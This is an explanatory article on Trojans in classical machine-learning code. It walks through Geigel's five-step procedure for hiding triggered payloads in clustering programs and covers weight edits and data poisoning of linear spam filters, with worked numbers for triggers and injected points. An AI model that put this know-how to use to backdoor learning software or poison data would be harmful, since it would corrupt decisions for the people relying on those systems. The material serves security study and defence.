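# Trojans in the code of classical machine-learning algorithms

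## What a Trojan in a learning algorithm is

A Trojan in a learning algorithm is hidden behaviour that an attacker has written into a program that learns from data. On ordinary data the program gives the results its users expect, but when a particular pattern (the *trigger*) appears in the data, it carries out a hidden action (the *payload*), such as returning a false label for one record or running code that has nothing to do with learning. The name comes from the wooden horse of Greek legend, and programmers were already using it in the early 1970s.

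Most research on such Trojans now concerns deep neural networks, but attackers can also tamper with the code of older, simpler methods such as clustering, linear models and decision trees. In the doctoral dissertation *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, Geigel (2014) built Trojans into three clustering methods and named finance, health care and security among the fields at risk.

### From data to parameters to predictions

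A *learner* is a program that fits a model to data. It includes the training code, which turns data into numbers (the parameters), and the prediction code, which applies them to new records. A *classical learner* is any learner other than a deep neural network.

The clustering method k-means sorts records into k groups without any labels to go by. The user chooses k, and the program begins with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean position of its points, the *centroid* of the cluster. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between points and their centroids,

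Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

where xᵢ is a point and μ(i) the centroid of its cluster. The procedure therefore settles down, though not always on the best grouping. Two honest runs from different starting centres can disagree.

Suppose k-means is run on six parcels weighing 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 kg, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the 1 kg parcel is nearer to the centre at 1, so the centroids become 1 and 7.6. In the second round, the three light parcels form one group and the three heavy ones form the other, so the centroids move to 2 and 11. A third round changes nothing. The parameters are 2 and 11, and prediction assigns a new parcel to the nearer centroid, so an 8 kg parcel joins the heavy group.

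A linear classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Its parameters are a weight for each feature of a record and one offset, and prediction is a single sum:

score = w·x + b.

A score above zero gives one label, and a score below zero gives the other. Logistic regression and the basic support vector machine both use this rule, but their training methods set w and b differently. Suppose a lender's model has a weight of 1 on income in tens of thousands, a weight of −2 on missed payments, and an offset of −1. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment scores 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the program approves the loan. An applicant who earns 30,417 and has missed two payments scores 3.0417 − 4 − 1 = −1.9583, and the program refuses it.

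### Where hidden behaviour can enter

An attacker can reach such a system through the training data, the stored parameters or the code.

*Data poisoning* changes the data a program learns from and leaves its code alone. Against the lender, an attacker would slip false records into the history of past loans, and the unmodified training code would then fit different weights. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a weakness planted this way and activated later by an input with the right trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites an attack on a recommender system built on a language model that needed to poison only 1 percent of the training data, and rates as low as 0.005 percent in other settings.

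An attacker who can write to the model can edit its parameters directly, without touching the training data. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* lists direct changes to the weights alongside further training and training on poisoned data. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes a variant that patches the parameters in the computer's memory. A *weight-level backdoor* is hidden behaviour that sits in the learned parameters while the program that runs them is unaltered.

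The third route is the code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists control of the source code as a separate capability from control of the training data or the model. Its examples of such code are the random number generator and third-party libraries. A *code-level Trojan* is hidden behaviour in the program that trains or runs a model. In the lender's case, it could be an extra test in the prediction code that returns "approve" if the last three digits of the income are 417. The applicant with an income of 30,417 and two missed payments would then get the loan, even though the weights would be the same as those produced by honest training.

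Poisoned data could not teach the linear model that rule, because a linear model that refuses an income of 30,416 and approves 30,417 must also approve 30,418, other things being equal. Code can be written to approve 30,417 and refuse the incomes on either side.

However, an attacker can tamper with one part of a system and have the hidden behaviour end up in another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. During training, the altered code created examples containing the trigger, gave them false labels, and added the error on those examples to the ordinary error. The network learned both tasks, and the hidden behaviour was stored in its weights, where it would remain even if the tampered code were later replaced with a clean copy. Something similar could happen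 with k-means if altered training code passed shifted centroids to unaltered prediction code.

Geigel sorts the weak points of learning systems into the data, the behaviour of the algorithm, and the underlying programming or hardware. His own attack also combines routes, since it needs both a changed program and planted data points.

The code of a learning algorithm consists of several pieces of software. Geigel divides a clustering program into preprocessing, the main algorithm and post-processing, and it helps to split the main algorithm further into training and prediction.

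Preprocessing turns raw records into usable numbers by filling gaps, converting units and scaling columns. A Trojan at this stage could recognise the income ending in 417 and set the applicant's missed payments to zero. The rest of the code would then do correct arithmetic on a false record, calculate 3.0417 − 0 − 1 = 2.0417, and approve the applicant.

Altered training code could fit correct weights on most data sets and skewed weights whenever a planted record is present. Anyone who refits the model with clean code might notice the skewed parameters. The extra test in the prediction code leaves no trace in the parameters, and neither does a change in post-processing, the stage that turns a score or a cluster number into a label, a report or a database entry. A program altered at that stage could even log the right score and still send out the wrong decision. Geigel placed the decoding of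 his payload in post-processing. He thought that filtering data beforehand could improve an attacker's chances, but he left preprocessing out of the study.

### Triggers and payloads

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a trigger as a yes-or-no test on the input, and their definition carries over to classical learners with little change. Let f be the honest program, g the altered one, and T(x) a test that equals 1 when input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Then, for a Trojan that changes results,

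g(x) = f(x) when T(x) = 0, and g(x) = y′ when T(x) = 1,

where y′ is the result the attacker wants. A neural network that has to learn both behaviours will usually match f only approximately on clean inputs. A code-level Trojan can match it exactly, because when the test fails the program simply carries on with the original routine.

In the loan example, T depends on one record. A clustering program processes a whole data set at once, so the trigger can also be a property of the set, such as a cluster growing past a certain size or a centroid landing in a chosen region.

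Either way, the trigger has to be rare. NIST includes this in its definition of a Trojan, since a trigger that occurs in normal operation would spoil the results and arouse suspicion. The digits 417 are a poor trigger because, if final digits are evenly distributed, one applicant in a thousand has them by chance. A test on 10,000 past applications would then set off the Trojan about ten times. Adding further conditions to the trigger would make accidental activation less likely.

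Geigel quotes a 1999 definition by Whalley, in which a Trojan is a program that the user expects to do one thing but that also does something else, which is unnecessary to that purpose and which the user would not approve of. In the study of malicious software, this additional action is called the payload. The definition leaves out the programmer's intent, and Whalley conceded that it may therefore include other kinds of program.

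A Trojan in a learner can have two kinds of payload. One produces a false result, such as a wrong label, a wrong cluster or a score that is too high. The other runs unrelated malicious code hidden in or delivered through the learner. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* covers both changes to a model's behaviour and malware that may run when a program loads the model. MITRE's *Embed Malware* adds that some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain calls that execute code on loading, and that a model carrying malware may still work as expected.

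A defender could detect a false label by giving the same input to a second, independently written program, which would produce a different answer. This comparison may not reveal a Trojan that runs unrelated code, because every label can stay correct while that code runs.

Geigel's experiments belong to the second kind. He chose executable payloads because they might be harder to conceal than plain text or simple operating-system commands, and spread them over data points that the altered program would recognise and reassemble. His experiments tested whether a clustering program could carry such a payload. They only indirectly support the idea that a clustering program could secretly put chosen records in the wrong cluster, although such a program is simpler to build.

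### What the attacker needs

To plant a code-level Trojan, an attacker needs write access to the code or to a channel that distributes it. The Trojan takes effect only if the code later receives an input containing the trigger.

Geigel describes two settings in which an attacker could have both. In the first, an insider at an organisation that analyses its data with learning algorithms has access to the programs or the hardware configuration, and may also see or even generate the data. In the second, the attacker distributes the software, either by posing as its supplier or by tampering with an existing distribution channel. If the altered program runs on machines the attacker can't access, the trigger has to arrive in data the victim accepts from outside, such as application forms or sensor readings.

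Geigel assumes that the attacker already has write access. He notes that an attacker could insert code into compiled files as well as source files, but he does not study the insertion itself. He also assumes that the attacker has captured part of the data stream beforehand and can rehearse on it. His work therefore provides evidence about what attackers can do with access, but little about how often they get it. Recorded compromises of software packages are better evidence of that.

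Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that this access is realistic. Much of the code in an industrial machine-learning system, they say, comes from people other than its operator, through open-source projects with dozens of contributors, commercial modules and outsourced build tools. In three of the most popular neural-network libraries they examined in 2020, the tests for the loss computation checked only the shape of the result, not its value. Their attacker also needs less than Geigel's, because he writes the code without seeing the training data, the training run or the finished model. They call the attack "blind" for this reason.

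According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though it adds that attackers can also mount them by controlling the source code. An attacker who controls the code doesn't need to touch the training data. If the trigger already occurs in ordinary inputs, the attacker doesn't need to plant it either. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to rate every review containing a certain name as positive, whoever wrote the review. With such a trigger, the attacker has to wait for a suitable input.

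### Why "Trojan" usually means a neural network

In current research, a Trojan is nearly always something inside a trained model. NIST's glossary defines it as a malicious modification to a model and also uses the word to mean "backdoor pattern". *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) uses "Trojan attack" as another name for a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons a model so that a trigger causes a particular behaviour. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) equates backdoor attacks with data poisoning and presents them as a threat to deep neural networks. A tampered k-means library would barely count as a Trojan under this usage.

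Capacity is probably part of the explanation. A deep network has enough parameters to learn a second task alongside the first, so a Trojan is easy to hide in its weights, whereas the lender's model has three numbers and an analyst can read them all. Another factor is that organisations download pre-trained networks or pay others to train them, so they often use weights from strangers. Fitting a linear model or a clustering to one's own data takes so little computation that few people need to import the result. Research fields also divide the work between them. NIST treats attacks on the platforms that run AI systems as ordinary cybersecurity and sets them aside, and a few extra lines in a clustering program look much like an attack of that kind.

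Related work on poisoning does cover classical learners. NIST cites attacks on support vector machines, linear regression, malware clustering and centroid-based anomaly detectors. These attacks mostly aim to make the model perform worse overall, without a trigger.

Two of Geigel's three targets, Kohonen maps and adaptive resonance, are borderline cases of classical algorithms because they are called neural networks. A Kohonen map is a grid of units, each holding a list of numbers as long as a data record. For every record, the program finds the unit with the closest numbers and shifts that unit's numbers and its neighbours' towards the record, so that similar records end up in the same region of the grid. Geigel mostly used a 50-by-50 grid. The version of adaptive resonance he attacked, ART-1, takes binary inputs and does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It opens a new cluster when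 a record does not match any existing one closely enough, and a setting called vigilance determines how close the match must be.

Neither method has the stacked layers of a deep network, and both group unlabelled records, as k-means does. They count as classical if the term covers any method that isn't deep learning. If it also excludes anything "neural", k-means is the only classical learner that Geigel attacked.

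## The published procedure for clustering algorithms

Geigel's attack on clustering grew out of an earlier attack on neural networks. Geigel (2013) trained a network on data that combined the records of an ordinary task with a hidden payload. Training encoded the payload in the network's weights, and modified code read it back out when a specific entry arrived. He built one version with a basic network trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, and another that added a gating function switched on by one of the inputs.

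*A Survey on Neural Trojans* describes a 2017 attack that needed only tampered training data. Geigel's network also needed altered code, because weights can't run as a program until something decodes them.

### Why clustering is harder to attack

In his dissertation, Geigel lists six assumptions behind the 2013 attack. The attacker controls the development of the program, whose user doesn't know about the side effect. The attacker also controls training and testing, can give the payload any statistical distribution, can set the algorithm's parameters, and can choose how to encode the data. Finally, post-processing can make up for anything the network fails to learn exactly. Such an attacker can keep retraining the network until it reproduces the payload.

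The attacker loses most of this control in clustering, because there is no separate training set to prepare. The user supplies the records to be grouped, and the program fits its clusters to them. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) similarly note in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* that attackers who work only through data can influence the result only by manipulating part of the data to be clustered, because clustering has no later test phase. Geigel says that his attacker "does not control most of the environment" and has to estimate what he could set before.

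Biggio and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into the data, the features computed from it, the algorithm, and the algorithm's parameters. Geigel's attacker knows the whole algorithm and part of the data, but has to guess the settings the user will choose, such as k in k-means, the grid size in a Kohonen map, or the vigilance parameter in ART-1.

This leaves Geigel with two problems. The first, which he calls the *density problem*, is that the algorithm receives ordinary and injected points mixed together without labels and has to put them in different clusters. He models each group as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, and the clouds' tails can overlap. If the injected points carry hidden data, an ordinary point that joined their cluster could corrupt the data, and an injected point that joined an ordinary cluster would leave a gap in it.

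The second problem is *cluster identification*. A clustering algorithm separates data into groups but does not indicate what each group represents. K-means starts from random centres, so the cluster numbered 1 in one run may be numbered 2 in the next. The altered program therefore needs a rule for recognising the injected cluster.

Both problems result partly from Geigel's own choices. An attacker who can rewrite the program could have it check each record for a pattern, as in the loan example, and ignore the clusters. The attacker could also hard-code some of the algorithm's parameters. Geigel mentions this option but leaves it out because he wanted to study the effect on the learning algorithm itself. His procedure therefore uses the clustering to sort records for the attacker, in five steps.

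### Step 1: choose a trigger and a reading order

The attacker first picks a property of the clusters that the altered program will measure. Geigel calls a property *intrinsic* if the program can measure it within a single cluster, such as the location of the centroid or the size of the cluster. Density, uniformity and shape can work in the same way. A trigger can also depend on how often certain records arrive within an interval, whether they arrive in a very unlikely order, or exactly when they reach a program that processes data as it comes in.

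*Extrinsic* properties compare clusters. The program might check whether two centroids are more than a certain distance apart, or whether one cluster is much sparser than the rest. Such a comparison can still work after changes to the data that would break a check for a fixed location. For example, if the user subtracts the same amount from every value in a column, the centroids move but the distances between them stay the same. The drawback is that the result also depends on the other clusters, which the attacker doesn't control.

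A location trigger in k-means depends on the position of a centroid. Suppose a program uses k-means with k = 2 to separate two groups of 100 sensor readings, one averaging 0 and the other 30. If the lower centroid is above 1.5, the altered code changes the label of one chosen record from "review" to "routine". On ordinary data, the centroid stays near 0 and the label doesn't change.

The attacker then adds 25 readings of 10. They are nearer to 0 than to 30, so k-means assigns them to the lower cluster, whose centroid becomes

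(100 × 0 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 2.

This is above 1.5, so the label changes. The other centroid stays at 30 because only the points assigned to a cluster can move its centroid.

The example depends on two guesses. If the user chooses k = 3, the best grouping gives the injected readings their own cluster at 10, the lowest centroid goes back to 0, and the label stays as it was. The attacker also has to guess how much data there will be. With n ordinary points at 0 and m injected points at a, the centroid passes a threshold t when

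m > n × t / (a − t).

The attack needs 18 injected readings when there are 100 ordinary ones, and 177 when there are 1,000. With 1,000 ordinary readings, the original 25 injected ones would move the centroid only to about 0.24.

A lower threshold would need fewer points, but the centroid would be more likely to cross it by chance. If the ordinary readings have a standard deviation of 5, the mean of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.5, and chance alone would move the centroid past a threshold of 1.5 in about one run in 740, and past a threshold of 1 in about one run in 44.

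Geigel's executable payloads have to be read in the right order, whereas a changed label does not. Some programs shuffle their records, so the altered code can't rely on the order in which they arrive, and the order has to be encoded in the points themselves. For k-means, Geigel hid the data in the angles between points arranged around a centroid. For the Kohonen map, he used the values that the map's units take after training or, in a second variant, the differences between neighbouring units. For ART-1, he used binary columns, with one part for the data and another for its order.

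Nothing has reached the victim's system at this stage, but the attacker's choices determine what a defender could find later. The program will contain a comparison that clustering doesn't need, such as a test of a centroid against 1.5. Geigel concedes that in his simplest k-means scheme, the injected points would form an outline on a plot that is easy to tell from a natural cluster. The ART-1 scheme could produce binary records that look unreasonably long beside data with small values.

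### Step 2: estimate whether the injected points will separate

As a trial, the attacker then mixes the injected points into the data he has captured, runs the altered program on the mixture, and measures how well the two groups separate. Geigel compares this to the validation phase of supervised learning, in which a developer adjusts a model before putting it to use. Geigel defines three measures for the trial.

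*Cluster density* divides the share of points in a cluster by the cluster's extent:

density = M / √(r₁² + … + r_D²).

Here r₁ to r_D are the ranges of the cluster (its maximum minus its minimum) along each of D columns. Geigel first defines M as the number of injected points divided by the size of the whole sample, but in the density formula he divides by the number of injected points instead. The density formula's denominator is a length, the diagonal of the smallest box around the cluster, so the result isn't density in the physical sense. If a two-dimensional cluster doubles in width and height, its true density falls to a quarter, but Geigel's measure falls only to half.

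The *degree of similarity* is the proportion of points that end up on the wrong side:

DS = (injected points in the ordinary cluster + ordinary points in the injected cluster) / all points in the two clusters.

Despite the number's name, the attacker wants it to be low, and zero means perfect separation. He can calculate it because he knows which points he injected.

The *degree of cluster distance* divides the distance between the two centroids by the spread of the data:

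DCD = ‖c₁ − c₂‖ / √(r₁² + … + r_D²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the centroids of the injected and the ordinary cluster. A high value means that the clusters are far apart relative to their spread. If the value is too low, Geigel advises reassessing or dropping the cluster.

For example, a sample might contain 100 ordinary readings between −2 and 2, with a centroid at 0, and 25 injected readings between 9 and 11, with a centroid at 10. If M is the share of the whole sample, the injected cluster has a density of 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. If the program separates the groups completely, DS is 0. If it puts five injected readings and two ordinary ones in the wrong cluster, DS is 7 / 125 = 0.056. With complete separation, the DCD is 10 / 4 = 2.5 using the spread of the ordinary cluster, or 10 / 2 = 5 using that of the injected one. Geigel's formula doesn't specify which spread to use.

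Geigel warns that DS doesn't distinguish between types of error. It can be high in a run where the trigger still fires because a centroid landed where the attacker wanted it.

All three measures depend on how well the captured sample represents the user's data. Geigel assumes that the data doesn't change much over time, so the intercepted data resembles what the user will process later. He also lets the attacker simulate the missing records by drawing them from a Gaussian distribution, which real data may not follow. He calls the density problem solvable in principle, but solving it requires good estimates of both groups. His simulations, in which he placed the injected points at random, had mixed success.

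Knowledge of the subject could help the attacker choose where to add points. In a census, for example, few people are likely to be over 100, so points added there would mix with little ordinary data. Geigel mentions this possibility but doesn't pursue it. However, such points would look odd to anyone who knows the data. The measures favour conspicuous outliers, so when Geigel scored candidate attacks, he gave extra credit for using fewer added points and for staying close to the mean of the data.

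A defender will see little of this step, because the attacker can run the program on his own machine. But the attacker first has to copy the data, which access logs may show. He may also probe the live system. For an online version of k-means used in intrusion detection, Geigel suggests that an attacker could estimate how quickly the algorithm learns by injecting specific data and watching whether a blocking rule responds. These probes would be among the records the system received.

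### Step 3: add points if the groups do not separate

If the rehearsal fails, the attacker tries to "stabilise" the clusters. He can add more points solely to pull a centroid, or block ordinary records that would pull it back. He then returns to the first step and rehearses again.

Geigel illustrates this with the Statlog (Shuttle) data set, a public collection of 58,000 records with nine numerical attributes. He took two columns from the first 10,000 training records and assumed that the user would look for two clusters. Inserting the points that carried the hidden data barely moved the centroids, so a distance trigger set to respond to that shift could easily have fired by accident. He then added random points around a single location, 50 at a time, until the centroid had moved far enough, which took 400 points.

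Those 400 points are 4 percent of the original sample. Geigel says that the large number of added points and the large distance could raise suspicion. The illustration covers only one pair of columns, one location and one value of k, so 4 percent is not a general estimate of the share of points such an attack must add.

Geigel wanted his k-means attack to make one of the centroids settle among the injected points. In the worked example, the injected readings pull an ordinary centroid towards them. This can happen because k-means places centroids to keep the total squared distance small, and a few very distant points can add more to that total than a group of ordinary ones.

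In a simplified version of the earlier example, 100 readings are at 0, 100 are at 30, and k is still 2. The attacker injects readings at −60. These can either join the group at 0 or have their own centroid, which leaves the two ordinary groups to share the other. With at least 15 injected readings, the second grouping has the smaller total squared distance. At −120, four are enough. A run might still stop at the first grouping, depending on where it starts.

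Greater distance therefore reduces the number of points needed but makes each one more extreme. It also changes the result in a way a user could notice, because two ordinary groups that always appeared separately are now merged into one.

Research on data-only attacks gives some idea of how many points an attacker might need. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) derives limits on how far injected data can move an anomaly detector's centroid. It finds that an unconstrained attacker can succeed, but that well-chosen external constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. The conditions studied include limited control over the traffic and a cap on the false-alarm rate.

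The number of points the attacker must inject also depends on how much data the program keeps. Geigel cites an analysis by Nelson and Joseph (2006), in which moving the centroid takes an exponential number of injected points if the detector keeps every point it has received. According to his summary of Kloft and Laskov, the number grows only linearly if the detector keeps a fixed number of points and discards others as new ones arrive. The attacker therefore has to guess how long the user's program keeps its data.

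These results are for unaltered detectors. An attacker who also controls the code can choose a lower threshold and use a smaller shift, but this causes more accidental activations.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker can add only a set number of points, which must stay within bounds such as the smallest box that contains all the data. Geigel sets no such bounds. Rejecting records outside the range of past data would stop the far-off readings in the example above, but not the readings of 10, which lie between the two ordinary groups.

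An attacker who only wants the clustering to go wrong may not need to alter the code. Biggio and colleagues describe data-only attacks that make the result as bad as possible, and others that hide chosen samples inside an existing cluster while disturbing the rest as little as possible. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) proves that "spill-over" samples exist for k-means, meaning altered points that cause unaltered points to change clusters. Altered code lets the attacker do more than cause misclustering, such as change the label of one named record or run a hidden program.

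The added points are also the part of the attack that someone who knows the data is most likely to notice. Geigel expects an experienced user to see that the results differ from earlier ones if the attacker unbalances the data too much. He suggests having an independent party write software that looks for outliers, and running a different algorithm over the data first.

### Step 4: replace the code

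Once a rehearsal succeeds, the attacker replaces the original program with the altered one, which lies dormant with its trigger fixed. If the lower group's average reading drifts from 0 to 1 in the following months, a threshold of 1.5 becomes much easier to cross by chance. If it drifts to −2, the planned 25 injected readings would bring the centroid only to 0.4, and the Trojan would not activate. The attack therefore depends on the data remaining steady and on nobody updating the program before the readings are injected.

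From this point on, the victim's system contains a trace even if the trigger never arrives. The size of the trace depends on the payload. Changing a label takes little more than a comparison and an assignment, while Geigel's executable payloads need code to find the injected points, convert them back into a program, and handle files. He expects a reviewer to find such additions more easily in source code or an interpreted language than in a compiled program, where they can be extremely hard to see.

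Trojans in the code will only be found if somebody inspects it. In a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), 54.8 percent of security researchers said they would manually inspect the source code of third-party models, as did 44.6 percent of machine-learning researchers and 21.8 percent of practitioners. The question was about models, so it doesn't directly measure how people treat clustering libraries. Actual inspection may also be rarer than these answers suggest.

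Geigel recommends better code reviews and says that the people who write a learning program should not also run it on the data. An insider who did both jobs could plant the Trojan and supply its trigger. If the jobs were separated, the insider would need an accomplice or another way to get the trigger records into the data.

### Step 5: inject the triggering data

Finally, the attacker inserts the points as he did in the rehearsal. If the program processes data in batches, all the points must be in the data set when the user runs the program. With an online version of k-means, the attacker can choose when the points arrive, and Geigel suggests using the extra points to control when the payload runs.

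The points also have to survive any preprocessing. If the user scales the sensor readings to lie between 0 and 1, no centroid can reach 1.5. Removing outliers could delete the injected points, and rounding could destroy hidden data that depends on exact angles. The user might also choose different columns from the ones in the rehearsal.

If the points get through, they remain in the data set as evidence unless someone deletes them. In the sensor example, a defender would find 25 identical readings of 10 and a centroid that has moved from 0 to 2. The centroid's move wouldn't show that the program had been tampered with, because an untampered copy of k-means would also put it at 2. A user who noticed the shift might reasonably conclude that the sensors had changed. The tampered code itself alters only the label of a single record.

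## Experiments with linear models

A linear model is easier to check than a clustering program because anyone with the weights can calculate a prediction by hand. An attacker can hide a trigger in such a model by changing either the weights or the code, and the two changes leave different traces.

### One spam filter, two attacks

Suppose a spam filter counts the exclamation marks (x₁) and links (x₂) in a message and calculates

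score = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1.5.

A score above zero means spam. A message with two exclamation marks and one link, or (2, 1) for short, scores 2.4 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.7, so the filter blocks it.

In a parameter attack, the attacker edits the weights, for example by giving a weight of −3 to a nonsense word that ordinary mail almost never contains. Adding the word to the message lowers its score to −1.3, and the filter lets it through. Messages without the word score the same as before, so a test on ordinary mail would show no change. The edit is visible in the list of coefficients, where the nonsense word now has a weight larger in magnitude than the other two combined.

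A code-level Trojan changes the prediction code and leaves the coefficients unchanged. As in the loan example, the attacker adds a condition, which here returns "not spam" if the nonsense word appears. Someone who recomputes the score of the triggered message by hand will get 1.7, which means spam, and see that the program gave a different answer.

Neither check catches both attacks. Recomputing the score with the edited weights gives −1.3, the same as the program's output, so it misses that attack. It exposes the other attack only if the person picks a message that contains the trigger. A person can read the weights of a filter that has three, but a filter with a weight for every word in its vocabulary may have hundreds of thousands. The attacker could also replace the −3 with weights of −0.1 on 30 rare words. None of these would stand out, but the message would have to contain all 30 words.

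### Why a trigger in the weights is a fixed shift

Let w be the weights, b the offset, x an ordinary message, and δ the pattern the attacker adds to it. Then

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

The term w·δ does not depend on x, so the pattern changes the score of every message by the same amount, −3 in the example.

Including the nonsense word once does not always get a message past the filter. A message with five exclamation marks and two links scores 6.1, and the word only lowers this to 3.1, so the filter still blocks it. If the filter counts repetitions, the attacker would have to include the word three times.

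The shift also has only one direction, so a pattern that turns spam into "not spam" can't also turn a legitimate message into spam. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) therefore used a separate pattern for each class when they planted triggers in linear classifiers.

The attacker also cannot make the trigger depend on a combination of features. Suppose he wants the filter to respond only when two particular words appear together. For each word to have no effect alone, its weight must be zero, but then the two together have no effect either. Weights of −1.5 on each word would add up to −3, but either word alone would be enough to release a message that otherwise scores 1.

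Altered code has none of these limits. It can let through the message that scores 6.1, reverse the unaltered filter's decision, or respond only when both words appear.

The derivation applies to models that add up their inputs directly. Decision trees, support vector machines with curved boundaries, and random-feature models (which first pass the inputs through randomly chosen functions) can respond differently to the same pattern in different records.

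### Editing the weights on a server

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested a parameter attack on a logistic-regression spam filter that they had trained on real email. The attack changes the trained model's weights but not the program's code. Instead of using a trigger, the attacker chooses particular spam messages in advance and changes the weights until the filter accepts those messages unaltered.

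This attacker controls the server that trains a customer's model. He may be an insider in a managerial role, an outsider who has broken in, or one working with the other. He knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and the weights, but not the customer's test data. Liao and colleagues assume that the customer can't check the model precisely because he lacks the computing resources or the money for a second provider. This is a strong assumption for a linear model, since refitting one takes little computation.

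The Enron collection used in the experiment has over 16,000 legitimate messages and over 17,000 spam messages. The model has one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 otherwise. It was trained on 80 percent of the messages and tested on the rest.

The attack starts from the honest weights and changes them in small steps. Each step reduces the sum of two quantities: the model's error on the chosen messages, measured against the labels the attacker wants, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights,

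α‖W_old − W_new‖².

The procedure stops when every chosen message gets the label the attacker wants. If it has not succeeded after 10,000 steps, it lowers α by 10 percent, which allows larger changes, and continues.

Liao and colleagues ran the attack 100 times for each number of target messages from one to five. With one target, the filter's accuracy fell by an average of 0.68 percentage points, or about 45 more mistakes in a test set of roughly 6,600 messages. With five targets, it fell by an average of nearly 45 points, which left the filter little better than guessing, since the two classes are almost equal in size.

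The form of the model helps explain the damage. In logistic regression, a step that corrects the answer for one message changes only the offset and the weights of the words in that message, all by the same amount. Suppose the target message contains 100 different words and scores 2. Ignoring the offset, the attack has to lower each of the 100 weights by slightly more than 0.02 to make its score negative. A non-target message that shares 40 of these words then scores about 0.8 lower. With several targets, these side effects add up.

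The nonsense word in the earlier example avoids such damage because no ordinary message contains it, but the attacker has to put it into every message he wants to get through. The attack on the Enron filter needs no access to the messages, but it works only for those he chose beforehand and any others that the changed weights happen to let through.

The same attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by more than 10 points with three targets and by 13.5 points with five. A convolutional network, a type of deep network for images, lost only 0.35 points with one target and 0.39 with two. The comparison supports the view that a deep network has more capacity for hidden behaviour, at least when the attacker has to store it in the parameters.

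Liao and colleagues treated a small loss of accuracy as a sign that the attack would go unnoticed, and called the 0.68-point loss "hardly noticeable". They did not ask anyone to look for the change, and they left defences to later work. Recomputing scores by hand would not reveal the change, because the program applies its edited weights correctly. A customer would need to compare the weights with the originals or with an honest refit.

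They also tried a simpler method, adding the target messages to the training data with the label "not spam" and training as usual. This worked in 5 percent of the trials with one target message and in none of the trials with two to five.

### Planting the weights through poisoned data

Poisoning is much more effective when the false records share a pattern that ordinary records lack. Cinà and colleagues tested this on linear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers (linear models trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights). In one task, they trained the models on 1,500 images to tell handwritten sevens from ones. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the lower right corner of some images and gave those images the wrong label, altering 10 percent of the training data in the standard setting.

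Models that were flexible enough learned to respond to the patch, while their error on clean images barely changed. When Cinà and colleagues plotted the weights of a poisoned support vector machine, the weights in the lower right corner had grown. This is the same kind of trace as the −3 in the spam filter, but here an unmodified training program produced it from false data.

Three things made the models learn the trigger faster: more poisoned images, a larger or more visible patch, and a weaker penalty on large weights. The formula for the shift explains how the last two are connected. To move the score by an amount c, the weights have to satisfy w·δ = c, and the smallest possible sum of squared weights that achieves this is

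c² / ‖δ‖².

To shift a linear model's output by 3, a patch of nine fully bright pixels (each with the value 1) requires a sum of squared weights of at least 9/9 = 1. A patch of 36 such pixels requires only 9/36 = 0.25. The larger patch therefore incurs a smaller penalty, but is easier for a person to see. Cinà and colleagues recommend a strong penalty on large weights because it makes small triggers harder to learn, even if it slightly reduces accuracy.

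The nonsense word in the spam filter works because that feature is unused in ordinary mail. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that such unused directions are enough for a poisoning attack on a linear classifier. Suppose a linear rule separates the clean data without error. If an attacker adds enough mislabelled examples that carry a pattern in an unused direction, a learner that minimises training error will, with high probability, classify ordinary data well and data with the pattern wrongly. The number of mislabelled examples required does not grow with the number of clean ones, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large data set.

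An attacker can also change a weight without fabricating records. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks on a logistic-regression filter for text messages in which the attacker only deletes or duplicates messages. The attacker tries to push the weight of an ordinary word, "your" or "send", towards negative values, so that the word counts as evidence against spam. Most of the changes delete spam messages that contain the word. One attack removed 8 of 161 such messages, and the other removed 7 of 39. An ordinary word is a poor trigger because many legitimate and unwanted messages already contain it, but a negative weight on it would look less strange than one on a nonsense word.

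Much of the older work on poisoning uses no trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated which training points would most increase the model's test error. The 2022 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* reports that a single point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15 and 20 percent. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) conducted what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, using data on health care, loans and property. A user who tests the model on clean data could notice errors this large.

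The fixed-shift limit does not apply to decision trees. A tree can store the lender's rule from earlier by checking whether an income is above 30,416 and then whether it is below 30,418. It can also require several conditions at once. The limit on triggers in the parameters therefore applies to linear models but not to all classical learners.

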